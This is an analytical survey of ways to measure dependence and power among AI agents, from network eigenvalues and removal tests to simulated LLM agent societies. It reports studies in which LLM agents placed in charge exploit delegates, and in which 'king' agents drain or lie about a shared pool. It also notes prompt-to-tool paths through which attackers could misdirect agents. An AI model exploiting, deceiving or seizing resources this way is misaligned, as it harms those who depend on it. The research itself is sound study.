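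The figure of 0.19 can't be right for these links. Give each human +1 and each AI trader −1. These numbers average zero, and links within a group contribute nothing because both ends have the same number. Each link between the groups contributes $0.1 \times 2^2 = 0.4$. The sum of squares is 8, so

$$\lambda_2 \leq \frac{2 \times 0.4}{8} = 0.1.$$

This holds however the traders within each group are linked. If each group forms a ring, which fits the published third eigenvalue, and the two cross links join four different traders, $\lambda_2$ is between 0.095 and 0.098. Cross links of strength 0.2 would bring it close to the published figure. With the stated strengths, prices take about 10 units of time to even out between the groups, which is about 20 times as long as within them, rather than 10 times. The network still splits between humans and AI traders, but anyone using the published $\lambda_2$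 to set an alarm would have started with about twice the correct value.

### Speed and separation are not influence

The example has a larger problem that correcting the number would not fix. The Laplacian treats every link as two-way, but dependence has a direction. The group describes its cross links as a human occasionally tracking an AI trader's prices, so the influence runs only from the AI trader to the human.

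The direction of influence determines who moves the price. Suppose the humans start at 100 and the AI traders at 110. If all the links are two-way and equally strong in both directions, each link raises one trader's price by as much as it lowers the other's, so the average stays at 105 and everyone ends there. If the humans follow the AI traders but not the reverse, everyone ends at 110. The AI traders then determine the price completely, even though the same traders are linked in both cases.

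The two-way model also doesn't support the group's argument that AI traders gain influence by agreeing among themselves faster. Making the links between AI traders ten times stronger would bring them to agreement sooner, but the final price would still be 105. Speed would matter if, for example, the market closed before the humans had time to respond, but an analyst would have to add that to the model.

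A split between humans and AI is ambiguous too. It might mean that AI traders have formed a market of their own that people can't influence, or that people manage well without them. If every human came to rely on an AI trader for prices, the links between the groups would get stronger, $\lambda_2$ would tend to rise and the split could disappear. The measure would appear to improve as people became more dependent. Existing versions of the Laplacian for one-way links would be a better starting point, although an analyst would still have to find out which way influence runs.

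Equilibria Network proposes tracking two other quantities. One is how often people occupy the bridges between parts of the network, a form of centrality. The other compares the second eigenvalue among AI agents with that among people, to see whether AI agents are reaching agreement much faster than people can. The group considers these conditions necessary, but not sufficient, for people to keep meaningful influence. It acknowledges, for example, that a voter whose views come entirely from information an AI system selected would still seem influential, because the vote affects the result.

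The group puts the probability that its claims hold at 85 to 90 percent. The Laplacian describes agents that average their neighbours' views, but the group says this approximation fails when agents form alliances, anticipate each other or deliberately seek out bridge positions. That would exclude much of the behaviour that an observer worried about power would look for. The group considers voting the least developed of its three applications, since different voting rules can change what the eigenvalues mean. It also says it hasn't shown whether markets, networks and democracies work alike or whether the same mathematics merely applies to all of them.

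The measures still need to be tested against a known loss of influence. A reader suggested trying them on past events, such as trade between blocs before and after sanctions. The reply was that good cases are hard to find, because they need both a clear history of who lost influence and enough data to draw the network. The group plans to track the measures in simulated groups of agents first.

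## How can dependence be measured in a working AI agent system?

The measures described so far all start from a map of who needs or influences whom. For a working team of LLM agents, somebody has to draw that map from evidence such as source code, experiments or records of past runs.

Access, use, influence and need each require different evidence. Code can show that the planner P has access to the payment agent M, meaning P can call it. A record of a run may show that P used an offer from the search agent S1. S1 influenced the order if P would have ordered something else had S1's offer been different. But P needs S1 only if P does worse without it, and P might not, since S2 might have made an equally good offer.

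| Method | Evidence required | What a link shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Static analysis | Source code | Access |
| Run traces | Logs of past runs | Possible use |
| Agent inventory | Declared links between agents | Use |
| Gradients | The agents' neural networks and inputs | Influence |
| Removal test | Runs with and without an agent | Need |

None of these methods directly shows that one agent has power over another. Power also depends on whether M can refuse a request and what P would do to change M's decision.

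### What the code allows

*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a static analysis tool, meaning one that examines a program's code without running it. It works on programs built with any of five popular agent frameworks, which are software kits for assembling LLM agents. Ordinary analysis tools follow calls from one function to another, so they miss many links between agents. A developer may give an agent a tool just by adding the tool's name to a list, and the framework then lets the language model decide whether to call the tool.

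AgentFlow turns the code into an agent dependency graph. The points in this graph are agents, prompts, models, tools, memory stores and control policies, such as a rule that a person must approve an action. Some links show which parts make up an agent. Others show which tools it can call and which agents it can hand a task to. The rest show where information can travel, including through memory that two agents share.

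In one example, a research agent can search the web and hand tasks to an operations agent, which can send emails if a person approves. No function call connects the research agent to the email tool, but AgentFlow finds the path between them, including the approval step. AgentFlow includes every path the program allows because it can't predict whether the research agent will hand over a task, which depends on the language model's output during the run.

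For the purchasing team, such a graph would show that P can call S1, S2 and M, and that only M can use the payment tool. This is roughly the information in the lists of actions and resources that Sichman's agents sent each other. It would also show that S1 and S2 are possible substitutes, since they have the same search tool. But the graph would not distinguish an agent that P never calls from one that P can't do without, because P would have the same kind of link to both.

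Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 Python programs from the code-sharing site GitHub. They looked for paths through which text in a prompt could reach a sensitive tool, because an attacker might use one to misdirect an agent. They found 4,357 of these paths in 238 (4.4%) of the programs. In 129 of those 238 programs, paths led to tools that send data outside the program, and in 41, paths led to tools that run commands or code.

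Two of the researchers checked 100 of these findings by hand and confirmed 73 as real risks. In 25 of the other 27, the path existed but the tool was less dangerous than AgentFlow had assumed, for example because it could only read files. So 98 of the 100 paths were real, and that figure is more relevant for mapping access. The researchers also checked 100 unflagged agents with sensitive tools and found nine risks that AgentFlow had missed. Most of these involved custom code or tools that the program attached while running.

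In a separate sample of 100 programs, AgentFlow found 1,008 links between components. Only 50 joined two agents, while 403 joined an agent to a tool or similar capability and 254 joined an agent to a model. A map that showed only agents would leave out most of what these agents can reach, including any model that several of them share.

A company can analyse its own code this way, but usually not the code of other companies' agents. In a market where agents from many firms trade with each other, an outside monitor would have to rely on other evidence.

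### What each step relied on

A run trace is a log of what agents did, in order. It might show that S1 sent P three offers, S2 sent two, and P then told M to pay for a printer. It usually doesn't show which offers P took into account.

*GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a booking agent that reads a price, holds a reservation and then confirms it. If the price changes before the confirmation, the booking fails even though every step ran in the right order. To understand the failure, an analyst has to know that the confirmation relied on the old price.

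GRADE represents a run as a graph with two kinds of links between steps. Execution links show the order of events. Dependency links run from an earlier step to a later one that used its result, and each has a label for the evidence behind it:

- An observed link means that the trace shows both steps using the same thing, such as a file or a database record.
- A declared link comes from extra logging, which developers add to record what each step reads and writes.
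- An inferred link rests on an assumption. The simplest assumption is that every step used all the steps before it.

The simplest assumption, that each step depends on every earlier step, produces a useless map. A run of $n$ steps then has $n(n-1)/2$ dependency links, whatever the agents did. Doubling a run from 10 steps to 20 raises the number of links from 45 to 190, so a roughly fourfold increase in dependencies would only show that the runs had become about twice as long.

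Observed links are better, but they also involve guesswork. For coding tasks, Zhao links each use of a file to the most recent earlier use of the same file. For one set of database tasks, he links every important change to all earlier database reads, because the trace doesn't show which reads mattered. He points out that an observed link shows that two steps accessed the same thing, but doesn't prove that one relied on the other.

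Zhao tested whether the dependency links help predict which runs fail, using 3,114 runs from six collections. He couldn't check the links directly because researchers have no large collection of runs labelled with what each step actually relied on. His baseline model used only the size of each run, such as the number of steps and tool calls. He then added four summaries of the links, including the largest share of a run that relied directly on a single step, a simple measure of how concentrated the dependence was.

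The predictions' score is the probability that the model rates a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, so guessing would score 0.5. The links raised the score in three of the six collections, from 0.619 to 0.665, from 0.628 to 0.713 and from 0.663 to 0.804, but did not improve it in the other three.

However, fake links predicted failure about as well as the real ones. Zhao made graphs in which each step depended on the same number of earlier steps as before, but on randomly chosen ones. Averaged over the six collections, the real links scored 0.0003 lower than the fake ones. In three collections, linking each step to the one before it worked better than using the real links.

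The real links lost their apparent advantage on SWE-Gym, a set of coding tasks, when Zhao removed other coding tasks from the training data. When he trained the model on five collections and tested it on the sixth, the real links scored 0.590 on SWE-Gym and the counterfeits 0.481. Without the other coding tasks, the real links scored 0.343 and the counterfeits 0.379, both worse than guessing.

The comparison is limited because two of the four summaries can't change when the links are rewired in this way, and a different model might make better use of the real links. Still, these results give little reason to trust that the links point to the right steps. That is a serious problem for measuring dependence between agents, since the map is meant to show which other agents each agent needs. If an analyst merged each agent's steps into one point, a wrong link could make the map show P relying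 on S2 when it had relied on S1.

The evidence for teams of agents is even thinner. Zhao also looked at multi-agent runs from a benchmark called Who&When, but these contain no record of what each step read or wrote. He had to infer the links between steps from their order, and the links added no information beyond that order.

The company could improve its logs by giving every offer an identification number and requiring P to include the chosen offer's number in its payment request. The log would then show, for example, that a purchase used S1's third offer. This would be good evidence that P used the offer, but not that P needed it, because P might have done just as well with an offer from S2.

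### Inventories of agents

A company can also record use when it registers its agents. Banks already keep inventories of the statistical models they use, for example to decide who gets credit. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose turning such an inventory into a graph of AI agents. It has an arrow from one agent to another if the second uses the first one's output or calls it as a tool. (These arrows run from the supplier to the user, in the opposite direction to those in a dependence network.)

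When an agent fails a safety or performance test, the system blocks every agent that uses its output, directly or through other agents. Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated this for a bank with 17 agents. When the agent that executes trades failed, the system blocked six others, including one that monitors trading limits and one that formats reports. The remaining ten kept working.

This result follows from the rule and from the links the researchers chose. They prove that the blocked agents are always exactly those downstream of the failure. The simulation therefore doesn't show that the six agents really needed the trading agent.

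The rule would greatly exaggerate need in the purchasing team. Suppose S1 fails a test. P uses S1's offers, so the system blocks P. It then blocks S2, M and the logger L, because they all receive messages from P. The whole team stops, although it could have kept buying with S2's offers. The rule treats every supplier as essential, so it can't represent an OR-dependence.

It makes more sense as a precaution against bad data. If S1 has been sending false prices, P may already have acted on them, and M may be about to pay. Having S2 as an alternative doesn't undo that. A company could use the same inventory for both purposes, but it would need one rule to identify agents that might have received bad data and another to identify agents that can't work without S1.

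### How strongly one agent responds to another

Researchers can measure influence more directly when a neural network turns numbers, such as the positions of other agents, into an action. The network's gradient measures how much the action would change if one of those numbers changed slightly. *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used gradients to study three simulated agents that learned to push a box around obstacles to a target.

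Let $|\nabla_{ji}|$ be how strongly agent $j$'s action responds to the state of agent $i$, meaning its position and speed. Chen and colleagues give each agent the score

$$D_i = \sum_{j \neq i}\big(|\nabla_{ji}| - |\nabla_{ij}|\big).$$

Suppose Agents 2 and 3 respond to Agent 1 with strengths of 0.8 and 0.6, and Agent 1 responds to them with strengths of 0.3 and 0.1. Agent 1's score is then $(0.8 - 0.3) + (0.6 - 0.1) = 1$. Chen and colleagues call the agent with the highest score the leader. Like Emerson's power advantage, the score is a difference, so two agents that respond strongly to each other can both score near zero.

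In one 50-step run, the target was at the top left. Agent 1, which started right behind the box, had the highest score for the first 12 steps, while the team pushed the box straight ahead. Agent 2 scored highest for the next 26 steps, as the box passed between two obstacles, and Agent 1 scored highest again on the way to the target. In a run with the target at the top right, Agent 3 scored highest in the middle part instead.

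The researchers then repeated the training with six different random starting points for the networks. With the target at the top left, Agent 1 led throughout in three cases, and in the other three the leader changed during the task. So teams with the same job and training method can develop different hierarchies, and an analyst who took only one measurement could mistake a temporary leader for a permanent one.

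The paper's main conclusion is that hierarchies emerge in such teams. But its procedure counts any difference between the agents' scores as a hierarchy, and three scores with many decimal places are almost never exactly equal, so even an untrained team would probably have a "hierarchy" by this standard. The changes of leader are more informative because they line up with the stages of the task.

A strong response also doesn't prove that an agent needs its teammate. In this task, each collision lost the agents 50 points, so an agent might watch a teammate closely only to avoid hitting it. Drivers respond strongly to a car that swerves in front of them, but they would be better off without it.

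The opposite error, missing a real dependence, is more worrying for someone looking for power. As long as M works normally, P sends it the same kind of request every time. P's actions therefore hardly respond to M, and a gradient would show almost no influence from the agent P needs most. Gradients can also miss influence on a choice with a threshold. If P always buys the cheapest offer, a small change in S1's price makes no difference until it crosses S2's.

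Gradients are also hard to apply to LLM agents. Outsiders can't calculate them without access to the model's internals, and these agents exchange text, which doesn't change by small amounts the way a position does. A simpler approach is to alter a message and see how the recipient responds. For example, an analyst could raise the price in one of S1's offers and check whether P still accepts it. This doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it too measures influence rather than need.

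### Removing an agent

The most direct way to measure how much agents need another agent is to run the system without it and see how much worse they do. Deleting the agent from a written list of abilities, as described earlier, shows only whether a goal is still reachable.

Let $V_P(N)$ be the expected value of P's goal when all the agents in the team $N$ are working. P's dependence on a group of agents $G$ is then

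$$\text{Dep}(P, G) = V_P(N) - V_P(N \setminus G),$$

where $N \setminus G$ is the team without that group.

In a made-up example, a purchase is worth 10 to P and succeeds with probability 0.9, so its expected value is 9. If either search agent is missing, the probability falls to 0.85, because the other sometimes fails to find a suitable offer.

| Agents removed | Probability of success | Expected value | P's dependence |
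| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.9 | 9 | – |
| M | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| S1 | 0.85 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| S2 | 0.85 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| S1 and S2 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| L | 0.9 | 9 | 0 |

The test correctly separates need from activity, since the busiest agent, L, scores 0.

Now suppose the company adds a backup payment agent that completes a purchase with probability 0.8. If M disappears, the expected value drops only from 9 to 8, so P's dependence on M falls from 9 to 1.

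This measure reflects both of Emerson's conditions. P loses more without M when it values the purchase more, and less when the alternative is better. If purchases were worth 100 instead of 10, all the dependences in the table would be ten times as large.

The result also gives a rough limit on what M could demand. If P cares only about this purchase, it has no reason to give up more than 9 to keep M's service, or more than 1 once there is a backup. M could get that much only if it were able to refuse payments and P believed that it would. If P doesn't know about the backup, it might still concede up to 9.

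Measuring M's dependence on P requires a separate test using M's goal. M can meet that goal without receiving requests, so removing P doesn't reduce M's success, and M's dependence on P is 0.

### When agents can replace each other

As with the written lists, removing one agent at a time can make a vital service look unimportant. The losses from removing S1 and S2 separately add up to only 1, but removing both together causes a loss of 9. The difference would matter if, for example, the company that provides the model behind both agents cut off its service.

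*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an extreme case in which three agents all produce the same perfect answer, worth 14. Removing any one of them changes nothing, so each appears to contribute zero, although removing all three would leave the team with no answer. The same problem arises if a company makes a copy of every agent in a team. Every agent then looks unnecessary, because its copy takes over when it is removed.

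The Shapley value handles this case better. It averages what an agent adds across all the orders in which the team could assemble, and gives each of the three identical agents a third of 14, or about 4.67.

In the purchasing example, P has to be present because the purchase is its goal, and L adds nothing. That leaves six orders in which M, S1 and S2 could join:

| Order of joining | M adds | S1 adds | S2 adds |
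| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M, S1, S2 | 0 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| M, S2, S1 | 0 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| S1, M, S2 | 8.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| S2, M, S1 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| S1, S2, M | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| S2, S1, M | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 5.83 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

S1's value of 1.58 is about three times its single-removal score of 0.5. The difference comes from the joining order M, S1, S2. When S1 joins in that order, the team has no other search agent, so S1 makes the purchase possible and adds 8.5. Removing one agent at a time from the full team never creates this situation.

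But the Shapley value doesn't show the loss from any particular removal. S1's value is 1.58, although P would lose 0.5 if only S1 disappeared and 9 if both S1 and S2 did. A monitor could use Shapley values to find agents that single removals had missed, then remove those agents in groups to measure the actual losses.

### How much testing is enough?

Removal tests get expensive quickly. A few trials are enough to show that P can't buy anything without M. Showing that S1 raises the probability of success from 0.85 to 0.9 is much harder, because chance alone could easily produce such a small difference. By standard statistical formulas, the analyst would need about 700 attempted purchases with S1 and another 700 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Each trial with LLM agents costs money, and the analyst would have to repeat the trials after changing a model or its instructions.

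Testing groups of agents takes more work, because a team of 20 already has 190 pairs. Static analysis can narrow the search by showing which agents have the same tools and might therefore replace each other. In the purchasing team, it would identify S1 and S2 as the first pair to remove together.

Another option is to use a model of the workflow to calculate the effects of removing an agent. Marino, van Binsbergen and colleagues did this in *Exploring Measures of Agentic Power for Organisational Workflow Structures*. They treated a group of agents as a winning coalition if its members can carry out all the steps needed to finish the workflow. In one example, two tasks run in parallel. Either of two agents can do one task, but only a third agent can do the other. The Shapley-Shubik index gives the third agent 2/3 and each of the others 1/6, the same shares as in the shareholder example.

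Marino and colleagues also tried a score that takes less computation, which is the number of later steps that can be reached only through an agent's action. All three agents scored 1/3, so the score did not reveal the bottleneck. The voting indices did, but the time needed to calculate them grew exponentially in tests with 6 to 20 agents. These indices also require a clear definition of success. In a workflow model, a purchase might count as complete once M has paid, even if P ordered the wrong printer.

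*Agents that Matter* (2026) compared removing agents from a team with a method that takes less effort, which is to give a language model the log of a run and ask how the team would have done without a certain agent. The model's answers did not match the results of actually removing agents. A log records what happened with the agent present, so it contains little information about what the other agents would have tried if that agent had not replied.

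Replaying old logs with M's messages deleted has a similar problem. Without M's replies, P might send new messages that the old log has no answers to. Removing M from a copy of the whole system in a safe test environment gives better evidence, as long as the copy includes the suppliers and people that P could turn to. Real outages can also help, but they may happen mostly when the system is overloaded and purchases would have gone worse even with M working.

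### What counts as removal?

The result depends on whether the analyst deletes M, makes it refuse every request, or replaces it with a weaker program. Deleting M might crash the software, so that even orders that need no payment fail. A refusal gives P a chance to look for another way to pay, and is closer to what M would do to put pressure on P. With a weaker replacement, the test measures how much better M is than that program, which may be a poor estimate of what P would lose with no payment agent at all.

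According to *Agents that Matter*, removal gives especially high scores to agents that the team's structure makes indispensable, such as an orchestrator that assigns work to the others. P is the orchestrator in the purchasing team. The team can't place orders without P, but the loss is brief if the company can start a new copy in a minute. P's score would then mostly reflect the decision to run the test without a replacement.

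Time can change the answer completely. Suppose P makes one purchase a day and M stops working. For the first three days, P can't buy anything and loses 9 a day. From the fourth day, an employee pays by hand. The extra effort reduces the expected value of each purchase to 7, so P then loses 2 a day. A one-day test gives a dependence of 9 per purchase. A 30-day test gives

$$\frac{3 \times 9 + 27 \times 2}{30} = 2.7.$$

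Both results are correct. The first matters more for whether M could force a concession on an urgent order, and the second for whether the company should worry about relying on M in the long run. A single number would be hard to interpret without a time period.

A longer test can also reveal dependence that a short one misses. P does just as well without L for a month, but if the company has an audit at the end of the year, it may discover that it needed L's records. The result also changes with whose goal the analyst chose. P's job is to complete orders, and L has no effect on that. The company also wants to pass its audit, so it depends on L even though P doesn't.

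Even when an agent has an assigned job, its performance can be measured in different ways. For P, the measure could be the number of completed orders, the money saved on them, or the number of employees who got what they asked for. If S1 is slow but finds much better prices, removing it might increase the number of completed orders and reduce the savings. P would then appear to depend on S1 if performance is measured by savings, but to be better off without it if performance is measured by completed orders.

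## Do simulated AI agents come to depend on a few of their number?

A removal test shows which agents an existing team needs, but not whether LLM agents that organise themselves would come to rely on a few members. Several researchers have simulated such groups. Links, work and gains were often concentrated among a few agents, but the researchers rarely measured whether the other agents needed them.

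### Choosing collaborators

Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, let LLM agents decide how closely to work with each other. They were looking for preferential attachment, the tendency of agents that already have many links to gain new ones faster. In its simplest form, the chance that a new link goes to agent $i$ is proportional to the number of links $k_i$ it already has:

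$$\Pr(i) = \frac{k_i}{\sum_j k_j}.$$

An agent with ten links is then ten times as likely to get the next link as an agent with one, so a small early lead can grow large.

The agents answered questions about stories or debated everyday topics, such as whether language apps can make someone fluent. Each agent got only one of five snippets of relevant text, so it usually needed information from others. The network started with four unconnected agents, split evenly between two types. The types differed in their language model or in the role set by their instructions.

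In each of 100 steps, three pairs of agents considered a link. One agent in each pair wrote a paragraph to persuade the other to collaborate. The other could refuse, or grant it a certain amount of text, extra rounds of conversation and reasoning effort. A new agent joined in about half the steps. The paper describes a testbed of 100 agents, but its default settings would produce only about 54.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy measured the influence of each type of agent by dividing the communication it sent by the communication it received. Stronger models usually had more influence than weaker ones from the same developer, for example GPT-4.1 compared with GPT-4.1 mini. But "Explainers" had more influence than "Verifiers", and "Proponents" more than "Opponents", even when the Verifiers and Opponents ran on the stronger model. Zhang and Krishnamurthy call this a glass-ceiling effect.

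The score itself may explain part of the effect. A Verifier examines what others say, so one would expect it to receive a lot and send little. The score also ignores volume, so an agent that sends two messages and receives one gets the same score as one that sends 200 and receives 100. The prompts told agents which model the other agent used, so GPT-4.1 may have been popular partly because of its name.

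### How much did the rules contribute?

A separate program picked the pairs, so the agents didn't choose which candidates they saw. The program first chose a type, favouring the one with more communication so far, and then chose an agent of that type at random. Zhang and Krishnamurthy justify this by pointing out that no agent in a large network can look at all the others. But this means the protocol already contains preferential attachment between types.

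A rough calculation shows how much difference this could make. Let $\theta$ be one type's share of all the communication sent so far. With the default settings, when the program picks an existing agent as the sender, the chance that it picks this type is in the long run about

$$\pi = 0.8\,\theta + 0.1.$$

If the agents treat both types alike, a type that gets ahead by luck gradually falls back to half, partly because newcomers are equally likely to be either type. So the rule can't produce a lasting winner on its own.

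Now suppose the agents slightly prefer one type, and would give it 54% of the communication if they saw both types equally often. A newcomer is the sender in a quarter of the steps and an existing agent in the rest, so the preferred type's long-run share solves

$$\theta = 0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.75\,(0.8\,\theta + 0.1) + 0.04,$$

which gives $\theta = 0.6$. The rule has turned a lead of 4 points over an equal share into a lead of 10. The agents' preferences would then determine which type wins, while more than half of the gap would come from the protocol.

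Measuring this directly would require repeating the experiment with equal exposure for both types. Zhang and Krishnamurthy report only a comparison with a random graph, in which links are spread evenly across a fixed set of agents. This is a poor comparison for a growing network, because an agent that joins at step 5 has many more chances to collect links than one that joins at step 95. The oldest agents would therefore have the most links even if every agent chose at random.

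### What concentration did to accuracy

Zhang and Krishnamurthy also froze the finished networks and let the agents exchange information for five more rounds on 50 questions. Both false claims and correct evidence spread further from central agents than from agents at the edge. Accuracy rose over the five rounds when the central agents were reliable and fell when they weren't.

They then weakened the links from the dominant type to the other type. Answers became somewhat more accurate when the dominant type was the less reliable one, and gradually less accurate when it was the more reliable one. All the agents in these accuracy tests ran on the same model, Gemini-3.5-Flash, so the results apply to differences between roles and don't show what happens when a weaker model becomes central.

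These tests measured influence, and the earlier ones measured links and communication. Agents' need for one another could follow a quite different pattern. If the program spread the five snippets evenly over 54 agents, about eleven agents would hold each one. An agent might need all five snippets (an AND-dependence), but it could get each from any of about eleven agents (an OR-dependence). Even the most central agent could then disappear without any snippet being lost.

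### Who does the work

In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) studied how evenly agents share the work in larger groups. They ran groups of 8 to 512 agents on coding, planning, reasoning and question-answering tasks, with five random seeds for each set-up. All agents in a run had the same model, instructions and tools. The researchers decided which agents could talk to each other, for example by arranging them in a chain or in a star with one agent at the centre.

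They divided the work into "claims", intermediate results that other agents can revise, contradict, merge or split into subtasks. In the largest groups, the busiest tenth of the active agents produced about 34% of the claims, which is 24 percentage points more than an equal share. The excess was smaller in small groups.

An equal share is too strict a baseline, because some agents will make more claims than others by chance. If 100 agents were equally likely to make each of 500 claims, the ten most active would still make about 18% of them. So chance could account for some of the excess, depending on how many claims each agent made.

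Venkatesh and Cui explain the rest by preferential attachment, in this case to claims rather than agents. If $x_i$ is the number of earlier responses to claim $i$, the chance that an agent works on this claim next is

$$\Pr(i) = \frac{x_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j x_j^{\beta}}.$$

When $\beta$ is 0, the number of responses a claim already has does not affect its chance of getting the next one. When $\beta$ is 1, a claim with ten times as many responses is ten times as likely to get the next one. The estimates of $\beta$ were positive and rose with group size. Work was also more concentrated in set-ups with a higher $\beta$, with a correlation of 0.97.

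But a claim may attract responses because it is good, or because the rest of the task builds on it. It would then keep attracting them even if agents ignored its popularity. Researchers could test whether popularity itself attracts responses by randomly varying how much of a claim's earlier activity agents can see.

The busiest agents were not always useful. Of the runs with the most intense activity, 68% failed. In those failures, the busiest agents contradicted others more and merged fewer results than in the runs that succeeded. When Venkatesh and Cui made agents merge their competing results before continuing, task success improved by 2% to 12%, and the top agents' share of the work fell.

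This study measured how active each agent was, not how much the others depended on it. Since all the agents in a run were identical, another agent could probably have written most of the elite's claims. The exception is the agent at the centre of a star network, because removing it would cut the others off from each other. The others do depend on that agent, but this results from the layout the researchers chose.

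### Joining a group and being exploited

Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, gave agents a reason to depend on others. Each of 30 agents could stay independent or hand its decisions to another agent, called a centre. The members of a group, including the centre, split a fixed cost of 1 per round. A delegate also lost 0.6 per round for giving up control, and the centre could take a further 0.4 from any delegate it chose to exploit. In a group of five, the payoffs per round were:

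| Position | Payoff |
| --- | --- |
| Independent | −1 |
| Delegate, not exploited | −0.8 |
| Delegate, exploited | −1.2 |
| Centre that exploits nobody | −0.2 |
| Centre that exploits all four delegates | 1.4 |

These rules make it possible to calculate need exactly. A fairly treated delegate in a group of five would lose 0.2 per round if the group disappeared and it had to work alone. If one delegate left, the centre would lose only 0.05, because its share of the cost would rise from 1/5 to 1/4. In a group of $m$, these two amounts are

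$$0.4 - \frac{1}{m} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{m(m-1)}.$$

As a group grows, each delegate needs the centre more and the centre needs each delegate less. In a group of 14, each delegate's dependence on the centre is 0.33, while the centre's dependence on each delegate is 0.005. In Emerson's terms, the centre's power advantage over each delegate increases with every new member. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues calculated that the fear of losing a delegate for good would stop a self-interested centre from exploiting it in groups of up to seven, but not in larger ones.

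Five matched pairs of simulations used GPT-6 Luna, the smaller of two OpenAI models in the study. In each pair, one simulation started with all the agents in a single group and the other with every agent independent. Each simulation had 20 periods of five rounds, and delegates could not leave during a period.

Several centres arose. At least two groups of three to seven members existed in 117 of the 200 periods, including some in every one of the ten runs. But the groups didn't last. They grew, sometimes to 14 members, then lost delegates after exploiting them and formed again around old or new centres.

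The experiment can't show whether agents choose to leave an exploitative centre, because the rules removed every exploited delegate at the end of the period. Returning was voluntary, but a delegate that had left a centre had a 50% chance of regaining that option before each later decision about joining. Agents also couldn't see how a centre had treated others, so a centre had no public reputation to lose.

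Under these rules, after the first period, centres exploited their delegates 53% of the time in runs that began with one group and 42% of the time in runs that began with independent agents. Centres took 92% of the total gains from delegation in the runs that began with independent agents. In the runs that began with one group they took 104%, so the delegates would have done better on their own.

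No particular centre was hard to replace, since agents volunteered for the role in 97% of the cases where they could. The delegates were weak mostly because they were locked in for five rounds, during which offers from other groups could not help them. A map of who could replace whom would not have shown this unless it also recorded how long each agent had to wait before switching.

### When centres use their power

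The researchers also showed the same situations to the larger model, GPT-6 Sol, and recorded what it would have done. Sol was about as willing to lead as Luna. But when placed in charge of a group, it started to exploit at least one more delegate in 42% of 1,988 decisions, compared with 32% for Luna.

Both models did this more often in groups larger than seven. Luna's rate rose from 21% to 28%, and Sol's from 31% to 44%. This fits the theory, since the centre of a large group loses less when one delegate leaves. However, a larger group has more delegates to exploit, so the chance of targeting at least one would rise even if the centre treated each delegate the same way.

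In the cases where Sol exploited and Luna did not, Luna's written explanations mostly mentioned the higher costs that would follow when delegates left, while Sol's mostly mentioned that new or returning members would replace them. Sol's reasoning was often sound, because groups did refill, but such explanations don't prove what caused a decision. Sol only judged situations that Luna's choices had created, so the results don't show what a society of Sol agents would look like. Delegates might avoid joining groups at all if every centre were more exploitative.

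### Being first in a market

Trade can also concentrate on a few agents because of how buyers choose. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which assistant agents shop for customers and service agents sell for businesses such as Mexican restaurants and building contractors. The assistants know what their customers want but not who sells it or at what price. They search for sellers, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay.

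The best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers, but only when their search results were ideal. Their performance fell sharply as the market grew. All the models also strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

Suppose the planner P in the purchasing team had this bias and S1 always answered a second before S2. S1 would get nearly all the work, so a count of accepted offers would show an extreme concentration on S1. But if S1 disappeared, P would buy from S2 and might even get a better offer. The concentration would come from P's habit and would show almost nothing about how much P needs S1.

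The habit could still make buyers need the fast sellers over time. If slower sellers close for lack of customers, only the fast ones will remain. Sellers could also invest in speed instead of quality because buyers favor fast answers. Measuring accepted offers over a few rounds of shopping would not reveal either change, so someone studying dependence would have to track how many usable sellers remain.

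### Kings who ruin themselves

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, assigned power by rule, so the experiment tests what agents do with a strong position rather than whether they gain one. It covers eleven language models and adapts an experiment that Cox, Ostrom and Walker ran with people in 2011. Four copies of the same model share a pool that starts at \$120. In each of up to 12 rounds, they take money from the pool, and whatever remains doubles, up to \$120. If less than \$12 remains, the pool collapses and the game ends.

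An agent that takes $z$ when the four agents together leave $R$ in the pool earns

$$\frac{z}{3} + \frac{R}{4}.$$

An agent that takes \$3 more therefore gains 1 and loses 0.75, for a net gain of 0.25. Each of the other three loses 0.75.

In the equal version, all the agents choose at the same time, and each can take up to \$30. In the "boss" version, one agent chooses last, after seeing what the others took. In the "king" version, one agent also chooses last and can take everything left. In a fourth version, the king can also lie to the others about the size of the pool. Borah ran each version five times per model.

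Giving one agent more power usually ruined the group. The share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds was on average 35% lower with a boss than in the equal version, 73% lower with a king, and 87% lower with a king who could lie. The models behaved very differently as kings:

| Model | Average share of the remaining pool that the king took | Average number of rounds the pool lasted |
| --- | --- | --- |
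| GPT-4o | 30% | 12.0 |
| o3 | 42% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5 | 38% | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40% | 2.0 |
| o4-mini | 90% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 1.0 |

Gemini-3.1-Flash kings took even less than GPT-4o kings, 15% on average, and the pool always survived. But this restraint could depend on the exact rules. GPT-5 kept the pool alive in every run with a boss and in none with a king. When GPT-4o kings could lie, they took 48% and the pool survived in only three runs out of five.

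A king that takes everything at once also hurts itself, giving up about nine tenths of what it could have earned. If the other three take \$15 each in the first round and the king takes the remaining \$75, it earns 25 and the game ends. If the king also takes \$15, it earns 20 and the pool recovers to \$120. Over 12 rounds, it would earn 240 this way.

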